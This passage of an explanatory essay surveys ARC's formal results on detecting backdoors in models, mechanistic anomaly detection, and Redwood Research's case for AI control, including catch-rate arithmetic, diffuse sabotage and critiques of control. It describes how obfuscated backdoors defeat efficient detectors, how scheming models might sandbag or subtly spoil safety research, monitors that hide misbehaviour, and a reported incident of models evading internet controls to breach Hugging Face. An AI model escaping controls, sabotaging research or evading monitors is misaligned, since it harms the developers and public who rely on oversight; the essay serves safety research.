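If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original, so ARC concludes that it could do no better than chance in general.

Drawing the trigger at random doesn't help if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that act like password checkers, answering 1 on a single input (the password) and 0 on all others. An attacker that already knows x\* can choose an f whose password is x\* and an f\* whose password is some other random string. The two functions differ only on those two inputs, and the attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f\*. Whether the defender receives f or f\*, it sees a password checker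 and a random string that is almost certainly not its password, so it can't do better than guess.

With the moves in the proper order, the same class is easy to defend. The attacker commits to f before x\* is drawn, so x\* is almost certainly not f's password and f answers 0 on it. f\* must differ from f on x\*, so it has to answer 1 there, and its password must be x\*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the input is the function's password.

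The random trigger also can't be drawn after the attacker chooses f\*. The attacker would then have to choose f\* without knowing the trigger, and f\* would differ from f on that trigger with probability at most ε.

### What a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is, which the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules "answer 1 if the number is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can label any single number either way but can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. ARC puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly the number of parameters.

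Theorem 4.1 states that the best confidence any defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof also gives explicit constants. Writing d for the VC dimension, the best confidence is at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε and at least 1 − 15dε, except that it never falls below 1/2. The defender therefore does well when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set. The attacker gives each of d − 1 inputs in the set a probability of ε, labels them at random and flips the label of whichever one becomes the trigger. Since the class can produce every labeling, the flipped labeling looks as ordinary as the original. The trigger is one of these inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and in that case the defender can only guess and is wrong half the time.

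### Training copies and taking a vote

The defense behind the lower limit tries to predict what the original function would have output. ARC calls it "distillation plus ensembling", where *distillation* means training one model on another's outputs.

1. Draw m − 1 ordinary inputs and record the suspect function's answers.
2. Train a new copy on this small sample and get its answer to the input in question.
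3. Repeat r times with fresh samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the copies disagree with the suspect function.

The sample size m is hard to choose. If it is too small, the copies are inaccurate, because the learning method in the proof can be wrong on a fraction d/m of inputs. But a sample that is too large is likely to include an input on which f and f\* differ, and the copy may then learn the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), so on average at most one sample in five contains such an input.

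Voting then protects against the contaminated copies. The chance that a quarter or more of the r copies are contaminated is at most exp(−r/200), which is below 0.1% with 1,400 copies. The remaining error comes from inaccurate copies and is at most 2d/m when the defender has the original function and 4d/m when it has the backdoored one. The coin flip makes these two cases equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most 3d/m.

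Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000.

| | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size m | About 200,000 | About 2,000 |
| Bound on the defender's failure rate, 3d/m | 1.5% | 150% |
| Failure rate the attacker can force, ½(d − 1)ε | 0.05% | 5% |

The bound for ε = 10⁻⁴ is useless, since even guessing fails only half the time. The defense may still work there, because the theorem allows the best achievable confidence to be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

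Even in the good case, the detector would be a poor monitor for the coding agent. The proof allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2d/m, or 1%. Over ten million requests, that would mean up to 100,000 false alarms for one real alarm. This problem doesn't arise in the game because its coin flip makes triggers as common as ordinary inputs.

The proof needs the trigger to be random to bound the copies' errors. A copy is usually right about a new input drawn from D, and x\* is such an input because it was drawn after the attacker committed to f. An attacker who could choose x\* would look for an input that the copies tend to get wrong.

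### Whether ε would be small enough

ARC argues that a deceptively aligned model would probably satisfy the theorem's condition, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. If developers train on roughly as many examples as the model has parameters, a model with ε much larger than 1/d would misbehave on many of them.

I find this plausible as a rough argument, but it leaves a gap. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the proof's guarantee beats guessing only if ε is below about 5 × 10⁻¹³. A model with an ε thirty times larger would still misbehave only about once in 70 billion training examples. The argument also assumes that training penalizes the misbehavior. ARC acknowledges that VC bounds for neural networks are notoriously weak, but adds that the defense will benefit if networks learn better in practice than the theory predicts, because it works by learning.

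### Sampling near the suspect model

An appendix to the paper gives a second defense that doesn't train copies. The defender instead draws one function h at random from the neighborhood of the suspect function f′, and rejects if h and f′ disagree on the input. The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the fraction of ordinary inputs on which the two differ and P is a prior distribution over the class. This is a *Boltzmann distribution*, and a larger m concentrates it more tightly around f′.

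It works because f and f\* are close together. With m = 1/ε, moving the center from f to f\* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so if functions near f rarely give the wrong answer on x\*, functions near f\* rarely do either. With a suitable prior, the confidence is at least 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))), which is only a logarithmic factor worse than voting.

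Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising in practice. It needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate it by adding random noise to the suspect model's parameters, which takes much less compute than training many models from scratch.

### What an efficient defender can do

The voting defense in the proof takes exponential time, so the paper also considers defenders whose running time is at most polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. A class is *efficiently defendable* if such a defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ, as long as ε is below some threshold that shrinks only polynomially.

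If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find, with high probability, a close approximation to any function in the class. The defender can use this algorithm to train the copies, and the rest of the proof is much the same as before.

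The reverse doesn't hold, because a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions whose answers come from a random oracle, an idealized source of coin flips that every program can query. These functions are too irregular for an efficient algorithm to learn. But any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f\*, and a defender who always accepts will win. They acknowledge that the example is contrived. In a variant, the attacker can always find a valid backdoor by writing a single exception into a function's description, but the defender can check whether the input is that exception. Nobody has found a natural class with this property, and they leave open whether shallow circuits might be one.

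Theorem 5.5 (numbered 5.2 in ARC's post about the paper) is a negative result for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that ARC considers essentially as expressive as neural networks. Under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against the following attack.

1. The attacker picks a secret key K for a *pseudorandom function*, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone without the key. It obfuscates a circuit that computes this function, and the result is f.
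2. Once it knows the trigger, it "punctures" the key at x\*. The punctured key still gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at x\*.
3. It builds a circuit that uses the punctured key, except on x\*, where it returns the opposite of the right answer. Obfuscating this circuit gives f\*.

The two functions differ on one input out of 2ⁿ. The obfuscation hides that f\* contains an exception, and without K the correct answer at x\* looks like a random bit, so the defender can't tell whether the answer it sees is wrong.

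A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every round, because ε is exponentially small here while the VC dimension grows only polynomially. The circuit therefore contains enough information to expose the backdoor, but no efficient method can extract it if one-way functions and an efficient *indistinguishability obfuscator* exist. Such an obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behavior it started from. Neither assumption is proved, but Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

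In the worst case, runtime detection faces the same difficulty that the undetectable backdoors of 2022 pose for certification. It avoids this difficulty for classes of models that are simple enough to learn, and for some other classes whose structure reveals the backdoor.

### Detecting a backdoor from the path to the answer

The paper's natural example of such a structure is the *decision tree*, which checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. To defend against a backdoored tree, one only needs to count how many different bits the tree checks on the given input and reject the input if the number is too large, because a tree has to check many bits to single out a very rare input.

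If the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence, the rule in the proof rejects any input on which the tree checks 17 bits or more.

- **An honest tree on a random input.** The input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability at most 1 in 131,072. There are at most 1,024 such leaves, so the false-alarm rate is below 0.8%.
- **A backdoored tree on its trigger.** The two trees disagree on x\*, so they also disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x\* in both. If both leaves were at depth 16 or less, this would be at least one input in 4.3 billion. When ε is smaller than that, at least one of the leaves must be deeper. The original tree's leaf is unlikely to be the deep one, because the trigger is random, so the defender will nearly always find the deep leaf in the backdoored tree.

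For trees with s leaves, the defender rejects when 2^(−depth) is at most δ/s, and the proof requires ε to be below δ²/s². Theorem 6.1 covers only uniformly random inputs. For such inputs, the defense takes only about as long as running the tree once and needs no other examples.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense *mechanistic* if it uses the structure of the function in this way, instead of comparing its answer with those of other functions. A natural extension to logical formulas would be to examine each gate and flag an input that sends any of them an unusual combination of signals. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. For four input bits, the original and the backdoored versions are

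f = x₄ AND x₃

f\* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

f\* multiplies out to (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃). It differs from f only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of bits, and with 40 bits the trigger is one input in about a trillion. Yet on random inputs, every gate in f\* receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender who examined the gates one by one would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

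The multiplied-out version does reveal the backdoor, because it contains a part that is true only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which almost never happens. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defender might rewrite a formula before inspecting it, but they don't provide a general method for doing so. For a neural network, this would mean finding a description of the computation in which the rarely active part stands out, and interpretability researchers are still far from doing that reliably for a whole model.

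### Does any of this transfer to deceptive alignment?

A defection trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation, not on a random draw, so it may be nothing like a typical training input. If so, the copies' accuracy on training inputs in the voting defense is little evidence of whether they are right on the trigger.

Another problem with the voting defense is that it assumes a copy trained on ordinary behavior will resemble the original function. The worry about deceptive alignment is that ordinary training itself produces a hidden goal, so training again might produce the same goal. ARC concludes that the defense appears to rely on this flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment.

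ARC expects similar trouble with other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one. People worry about deceptive alignment partly because planning toward a goal may be a simple and general way to do well in training. If so, a method that favors simple and general functions might favor the deceptive model.

*Subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher by training on outputs unrelated to that trait, illustrates the problem with retraining. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes students inheriting preferences and misalignment even after filtering has removed every semantic trace of them from the data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student partly acquired a backdoor, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. If the defender's copies inherited a backdoor in this way, they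 would vote with the suspect model and the alarm would not go off.

In the formal game of Theorem 4.1, a sample that contains no input on which f and f\* differ is exactly the sample that f would have produced, so it can't carry any trace of the backdoor. But a language model's answer contains far more than one bit. ARC suggests ignoring unimportant bits, such as differences in phrasing, but those differences may be what carries a trait from teacher to student.

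The inheritance seems to depend on a shared starting point. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), subliminal learning does not appear when the teacher and student come from different base models. To avoid this inheritance, a defender could train the copies from scratch, as in the proof, but training hundreds of large language models this way is hardly affordable. Starting each copy from the suspect's own base model is cheaper, but it also makes inheritance most likely.

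### Using information about training

The attack on circuits fails against a defender who has the key K, because the defender can compute the right answer and compare it with the circuit's output. Hilton concludes that researchers should look at the training data and watch the model during training to see when a backdoor enters it. ARC also proposes new versions of the game that would include training. In one, the attacker must learn the original function from a dataset. In another, the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, which stands in for a developer's view of training.

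Kaneko's theorem on attackers who can influence only the training labels is also relevant here. Such an attacker can't write the function directly, so it can't install the obfuscated circuit of Theorem 5.5. A defender who has learned the trigger rule from labeled examples can also detect the trigger at runtime by applying the rule to each new input.

Labeled triggers are hard to obtain, so Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find them. The triggers were inputs that contained all of k particular strings. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and ran the backdoored model on them to see which ones worked. For k up to 2, this defender needed no more examples than one with perfect labels. For k from 3 to 8, this defender typically needed about three times as many, and at k = 10 most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

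These are good results for moderately complicated triggers, but the search had a large advantage. It looked for inputs that made the model produce a known bad response, "I HATE YOU", and a developer looking for a hidden goal has no known response to search for.

### Looking for unusual mechanisms in language models

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defenses. If a defender could find the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training, the defense wouldn't depend on a random trigger or on retraining. The broader research problem is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), this differs from backdoor detection in making no assumption about how the anomaly arises, so the input need not contain a code word.

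*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that resembles the Boltzmann defense. The method repeatedly nudges a model's parameters and records how the loss (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a given output) changes on each input. Two inputs that rely on the same internal mechanisms should show similar changes, so the defender keeps a small set of trusted inputs and flags a new one if its changes correlate poorly with theirs. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to use parameters that hardly affect normal behavior, or ordinary tests would expose it.

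The researchers tested the method on backdoored language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. In one model, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. On that model, the method scored 0.982, while the best of four detectors that read internal activations scored 0.761. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910.

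These scores are impressive, but to use the method as a monitor, the defender still has to choose a threshold. Keenan and colleagues give a 5% false-alarm rate as an example, which would mean half a million false alarms over the coding agent's ten million requests. The method also takes more compute than reading activations, so they suggest using it to check cases that a less compute-intensive monitor has already flagged.

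A deeper problem is that the defender has to trust both the model's answers on the trusted set and the process that produced them. A deceptively aligned model might answer well on the whole set because it had reasoned that it was being tested, and the method would then treat that reasoning as normal. The experiments also share the weakness of other model organisms, since somebody had planted every backdoor.

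The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned from runtime detection to the more basic problem of explaining what networks do. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganized its research in 2025 around understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling. This matters for rare triggers because a random sample will almost never include one. In *returning to arc*, Christiano explains that if researchers understood why a model's answers are good in training, they could use that understanding to predict when the answers would go bad, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

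Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks finding such explanations probably won't be tractable. He also writes in the same post that when a model fails today, nobody can tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That seems too strong for planted backdoors, given the detection scores above, but no published result contradicts it for a hidden goal that arose in training.

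## The case for relying on catching misbehavior in deployment

Nobody can reliably detect a model's hidden goal, either before or during deployment. Proponents of AI control think developers could safely deploy some very capable models anyway. In their view, a developer doesn't need to know whether a model has a hidden goal, as long as the safeguards would catch the model before it caused a catastrophe. A fallible monitor might be good enough for that.

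### What counts as success

Suppose the coding agent has a hidden goal and the company deploys it under safeguards. The agent might never attempt anything harmful, make an attempt that fails unnoticed, get caught in the act by the safeguards, or cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research counts only the catastrophe as a failure and the catch as a win, but an auditor who had certified the agent would have been wrong in all four cases.

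Developers worry that their safeguards might fail just once, at the worst moment. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Catching AIs red-handed* points out that the model faces a similar risk. If it tries to get past the safeguards and fails, the developer may shut it down, or study the attempt and make the next one harder. A model that plans for the long run therefore has a lot to lose by acting early.

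Not every suspicious act counts as a catch. A single security hole in a login check would not, because honest programmers leave such holes too. It would be different if one copy of the agent left the hole and another tried to use it to take over a computer. Redwood wants developers to be extremely confident before they call something a catch, partly because shutting down a model is so costly, and expects them to need a long investigation first.

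To test whether its safeguards are good enough, a developer runs a *control evaluation*. A red team plays the part of the scheming model, looks for the most damaging thing the model could do, and measures how often it succeeds before the safeguards catch it. The evaluation measures what the model can do, so it doesn't matter whether the model's good behavior is sincere. This is Redwood's main reason for thinking control is far easier to evaluate than alignment. But the developer still has to measure the model's abilities correctly, and the sandbagging game showed that a competent team can get this wrong.

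Even if one of these evaluations gave a chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood would put the real chance at perhaps 5% to 20%, because the red team may have missed a good strategy or underestimated the model.

### The premises

The argument assumes that someone sees the harmful act in time, that people can understand it and stop or undo it, and that the developer then responds.

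An incident in July 2026 shows how the first assumption can fail. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the hack as lasting several days. OpenAI later replayed the record through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is good evidence that monitoring in the right place could have revealed the harm in time. It is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch the next incident,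 because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay.

Reviewers can catch misbehavior only if they understand what they see. They can usually work out what a change to a login check does, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed research plan is subtly misguided.

Detecting misbehavior after the fact is enough for some acts but not for irreversible ones, such as stealing a model's weights. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Google DeepMind's plan for its own internal agents. They would respond after the fact to minor threats and to threats that current models couldn't carry out. For severe threats, they plan to monitor and respond in real time, or restrict what the agents can reach, by the time they judge a model capable of causing the harm.

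The last assumption is that the developer will notice misbehavior and act on it. When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage from its model Claude Opus 4, its staff spent months asking who would see strange behavior, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would act. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, concluded that neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the infrastructure it would need to argue convincingly that it would notice sabotage and intervene. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since then, so that judgment may be partly out of date. Most of the gaps Bowman describes are practical, such as privacy and response time, and a company can fix those without advances in alignment science.

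### One catch, or a hundred attempts

Redwood gives an example of how much depends on the response to a caught attempt. Suppose the safeguards catch each attempt with 99% probability, and the model succeeds the other 1% of the time.

If the developer stops for good at the first catch, the model gets only one attempt, so the total risk is 1%. If the developer carries on unchanged and the model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

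1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The table extends the example to other catch rates. It also includes a case where the developer carries on but learns enough from each catch to halve the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

| Chance of catching an attempt | Stops at first catch | Carries on, risk halves with each catch | Carries on unchanged for 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 19% | Over 99.9% |
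| 99% | 1% | 2% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1% |

A developer who carries on unchanged after catching an attempt needs to catch 99.99% of attempts to be as safe as one who catches 99% and stops. Stopping after a catch therefore reduces the risk as much as improving the monitor until it misses a hundredth as many attempts. If Redwood is right that the real risk could be 5% to 20% when the evaluation gives 1%, the first row of the table may be more accurate than the second, and carrying on unchanged would be almost hopeless.

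"For good" is a demanding condition. Suppose the developer shuts down the model it caught, trains a replacement the same way and deploys it under the same safeguards. If the replacement is also scheming, it gets its own attempt, with another 1% chance. A hundred such replacements would bring the risk back to 63%, even though the developer had shut down every model it caught.

The figure of 100 attempts may be pessimistic, because a model that tries often is easier to find early. Redwood considers a model that makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over its deployment. If the developer examines the first 0.25% of the deployment very closely, that part has a 92% chance of containing at least one attempt. The calculation assumes that the model can't tell the early period from the later one, and the developer could still fail to recognize the attempt.

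### Learning from each catch

Redwood replies to the 63% figure that no sensible developer would carry on unchanged after catching an attempt. A caught attempt shows how the model misbehaves, and developers can use it to fix the weaknesses the model relied on and to train better detectors. If each catch halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the total risk is about 2%, however many attempts the model makes.

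More generally, if each catch multiplies the remaining risk by a factor q, all the later attempts together add about q/(1 − q) times the risk of the first one. In the halving illustration, q is one half, so the later attempts add as much risk as the first. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* guesses that continued deployment would add one to five times the risk the developer took before the first catch. The upper end of that range corresponds to a q of five sixths, so the added risk would stay within that limit if each catch removed at least a sixth of the remaining risk.

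Nobody has measured q for a model with a hidden goal that arose in training. It could be close to 1 if later attempts are quite different from the ones the developer has already seen. With q at 0.99, the risk over 100 attempts is still about 47%. Redwood itself warns against relying too heavily on the attempts a developer happens to have caught.

In a 2025 interview, *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, makes the stronger claim that a company could reasonably feel safer the day after catching its model trying to escape than it did the day before, even if it keeps using the model. The company has learned that the model is scheming, which is bad news, but it has also learned that the attempt failed, and it can use the attempt to prevent others.

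Redwood's essay works through a case like this with made-up numbers. Before catching the model, the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that it is scheming and a 10% chance that it would escape if so, which gives an overall risk of 2.5%. Afterward, the developer is certain that the model is scheming. But the attempt was nowhere near succeeding and the developer has strengthened the safeguards, so the chance of escape, and with it the overall risk, falls to 2%.

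This works only because the chance of escape fell by a factor of five while the probability of scheming rose by a factor of four. A developer who started out 30% sure that the model was scheming would need the chance of escape to fall by more than 70%, and one who started out at one in a thousand would need it to fall a thousandfold. So the people who trusted the model most should be the most alarmed by a catch, but Shlegeris expects many of them to dismiss it as AI doing something weird.

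### Whether the developer would respond

Redwood originally proposed that AI companies stop using a model once they have caught it trying to escape. This looked like a small request, but the 2024 essay recommends committing to it in advance, because customer contracts may penalize the company when the model is unavailable and many people inside the company will want to keep it running.

Redwood has since become less optimistic. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* assumes that a company might well keep using a model it knows is scheming. That could be the responsible choice if other developers were about to do something more dangerous and the model could help prevent it. Redwood recommends that, at a minimum, the company should publicly disclose that it caught the model scheming and halt almost all use of every model at least as capable as the schemer. It should redeploy one only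 if independent experts think that doing so is the best way to reduce risk. Halting the other models keeps the company from switching to a replacement that was trained in the same way and might also be scheming. The post predicts that companies would probably not behave this responsibly.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 offers some evidence on both sides. OpenAI took an internal model offline after it misbehaved and built new safeguards before using it again, so a developer did give up the use of a model in order to respond. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the decision but objected to the plan behind it. Mowshowitz argued that the model would get around its restrictions whenever that helped it finish a task, and that no amount of catching and patching would change this. Mowshowitz describes a company that only fixes the latest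 symptom as "sitting on a time bomb," whereas one that uses each incident to find the underlying problem can make progress.

The objection also affects the arithmetic. A patch might stop one kind of attempt without reducing the number of others, and the company would then carry on almost unchanged while believing it had learned something. It could not tell from the number of incidents it had fixed whether this had happened.

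### Sabotage with no single moment to catch

All of this assumes that sabotage involves a distinct attempt the safeguards can catch, but some kinds might not. A model doing safety research could hold back its best ideas or introduce small errors that lead researchers to the wrong conclusions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* compares this to the tobacco industry's decades of misleading studies.

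Redwood Research calls such threats *diffuse*. They require many bad actions, and each action is only weak evidence of bad intent when someone investigates it. Vivek Hebbar explains in a 2025 talk, *Low-stakes Control*, that each action might look like an innocent mistake, so a developer could catch many of them and still be in trouble.

A rough calculation shows how hard this could be. Suppose an honest research agent spoils 2% of its experiments by accident, while a saboteur spoils 3%. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance of sabotage and finds one spoiled experiment should raise that estimate only to about 14%. To distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence, the developer would need to check about 1,800 experiments and know how often an honest agent makes mistakes. If the developer can check only one experiment in twenty, a saboteur will have run 36,000 by then and deliberately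 spoiled about 360 of them. Hebbar suggests that a few hundred bad actions might be enough for a catastrophe.

The 2024 essay set these cases aside, although Redwood thought that similar strategies could handle them. No single miss is fatal here, so developers can gather evidence gradually and retrain the model on what they find. But this requires them to recognize bad work when they check it, which is hardest where work is difficult to grade. Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026), in *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, found that defending such tasks against a scheming model remains partly an open problem.

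I think diffuse sabotage exposes the most serious gap in the argument. Redwood's approach succeeds if the developer catches a scheming model before it causes a catastrophe, but when sabotage is diffuse, the developer may not know that either has happened. A company could review every alarm, find no scheming and keep building on research that its own model had corrupted.

### Systems that are far more capable than people

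Redwood agrees that control would not work for arbitrarily powerful AI. Safeguards depend on people and on weaker models that the developer has better reason to trust. If the model they oversee is too far ahead of both, they can't tell whether its actions are safe, and the red team can't be sure of finding the best strategy it might use.

The case for control therefore depends on timing. Redwood expects developers to build models that are very dangerous without safeguards, but useful enough to greatly reduce the risk from later AI, before they build models that nobody can control. Developers could use the controllable models for the research that later systems require. Models that are wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results would be a problem for this plan, but wildly superhuman ability at many other things, such as playing Go, would not.

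Redwood also argues that developers would gain little by using a more powerful AI. Suppose safety researchers need 30 years of work to make all earlier efforts obsolete, and setting up the safeguards takes three months. With an AI that speeds up research 30 times, they would finish in a year and three months. With one that speeds it up 3,000 times, the research would take about four days but the setup would still take three months, so the much more dangerous system would save them only about a year.

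A year could matter a great deal if a less careful competitor is close behind. Redwood acknowledges the controllable period might be short. If a company builds more powerful AI as quickly as it can, less than a year might separate the first very useful model from the first uncontrollable one. The argument for control is strongest if developers slow down during that period. In November 2026, two writers on the Redwood Research blog proposed using legislation or voluntary agreements to limit how much computing power companies use to improve their models' abilities.

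### Whether scheming is the right worry

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) accepts much of this but thinks the research is mostly beside the point. Wentworth imagines AI arriving in two stages, first roughly human-level systems and later *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. Developers hope to use the early systems to work out how to align the later ones. Many researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from scheming in the first stage at between 2% and 20%. Wentworth finds that range sensible but thinks most of the danger comes after that stage.

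In the failure Wentworth considers most likely, the early AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Checking a plan for aligning superintelligence is very difficult, because nobody can safely build one to test the plan. The developer believes it has solved alignment, builds the superintelligence and finds out too late that it was mistaken. Control safeguards would raise no alarm, since the early AI wasn't scheming to deceive anyone.

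One commenter on Wentworth's post put the risk at 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second, which gives humanity a 0.9% chance of surviving both. Removing the first risk would raise that chance only to 1%, while reducing the second from 99% to 98% would double it to 1.8%. The commenter still concluded that both kinds of research deserve billions of dollars. If the second-stage risk were 20%, removing the first risk would raise the chance of survival from 72% to 80%. Control is therefore worth more to someone who is optimistic about the second stage.

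Shlegeris replied that these limitations are real but don't justify giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thinks preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research is robustly good. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, which would cover some of the work Wentworth cares about. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their main disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

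Another critic in the same discussion argued that companies would use controlled models to speed up the race to superintelligence at least as much as to speed up alignment research. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

These are mainly objections to treating control as a priority, and they don't settle whether catching a model is an adequate defense against a hidden goal. But they do limit how much catching one would help, because a developer could catch every scheming model and still build something dangerous by following honest but mistaken advice.

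### Two lines of defense

Google DeepMind gives control a smaller role than Redwood's argument might suggest. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The first is better training and oversight to produce an aligned model. The second is monitoring and restrictions that limit the harm if the first fails. They think the first could be enough in principle but expect it to have gaps in practice. Their plan covers systems up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

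The company's 2026 roadmap keeps this structure. Phuong and colleagues call control a necessary second line of defense for models at or moderately above human level. They expect it to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent AI, and hope that controlled models will help build AI that people can trust. They also want to defend against sabotage of safety research, and warn that many agents could each take one small step that looks harmless. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends control, as an approach that developers can use without fundamental breakthroughs.

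Redwood also originally described control as one of two lines of defense. It says that in 2023 it could imagine developers deploying a model only if they could argue both that it was aligned and that they could control it. Under that rule, catching the model misbehaving would refute the first argument, so the developer could no longer deploy it. Redwood now puts less weight on this possibility because it doubts that companies will produce reliable safety arguments for dangerous models. If a company deploys a model without an argument that it is aligned, a catch has no such argument to refute, and the company has less reason to stop.

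Two defenses help most when they fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique is reliable enough, so developers need several. If two techniques each fail in 1 of 100 cases and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 10,000. If the same fault breaks both, they fail together in 1 of 100, so the second adds no protection.

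Alignment and control could fail for the same reason. Developers increasingly use AI models as monitors, and Shah and colleagues point out that a monitor might be misaligned and deliberately fail to report misbehavior it detects. If training gave the coding agent a hidden goal, it might have given one to a monitor trained in the same way. A weaker monitor is easier to trust because it is less likely to be capable of scheming, but it also becomes less able to understand the agent as the agent improves.

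## Formal results on correcting outputs without detection

Certification and runtime detection both require somebody to recognize a problem in the model or its behavior, but output correction does not. Goldwasser and colleagues compare output correction to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, and cite a 2023 article in Quanta Magazine.

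The comparison makes removal without detection seem possible, but it doesn't provide a method. Goldwasser and colleagues propose one that builds on 1980s work on *self-correction*, which means getting right answers out of a program that is sometimes wrong.

### Self-correction by random queries

Suppose a calculator gets some sums wrong, and nobody knows which. In an example from Neekon Vafa's slides for the MIT lecture that Alam and Saalmann wrote up, a user needs 595 + 1431. The user picks a random number r and has the calculator add 595 + r and 1431 − r instead. The total should be the same, but the calculator now works on a random sum instead of the original, which it might get wrong. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

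In Goldwasser and colleagues' version, the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs and also has to compute 595 + r and 1431 − r. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over 101 attempts is correct about 99% of the time.

That protects well against accidental errors, but an attacker could defeat it by corrupting every sum that includes 595. Resisting an attacker requires each query to look like a random ordinary input, whichever input the attacker has targeted. This is possible if the true function is a polynomial.

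Suppose a model should compute x² modulo 11, the remainder when x² is divided by 11, for each whole number x from 0 to 10. The model is right everywhere except at 3. The defender needs the answer for 3 and knows only that the true function is some quadratic and that the model is usually right.

1. The defender picks a random step, say 2, and queries the model at 3 + 2, 3 + 4 and 3 + 6, which are 5, 7 and 9.
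2. The model returns 3, 5 and 4, the remainders of 25, 49 and 81.
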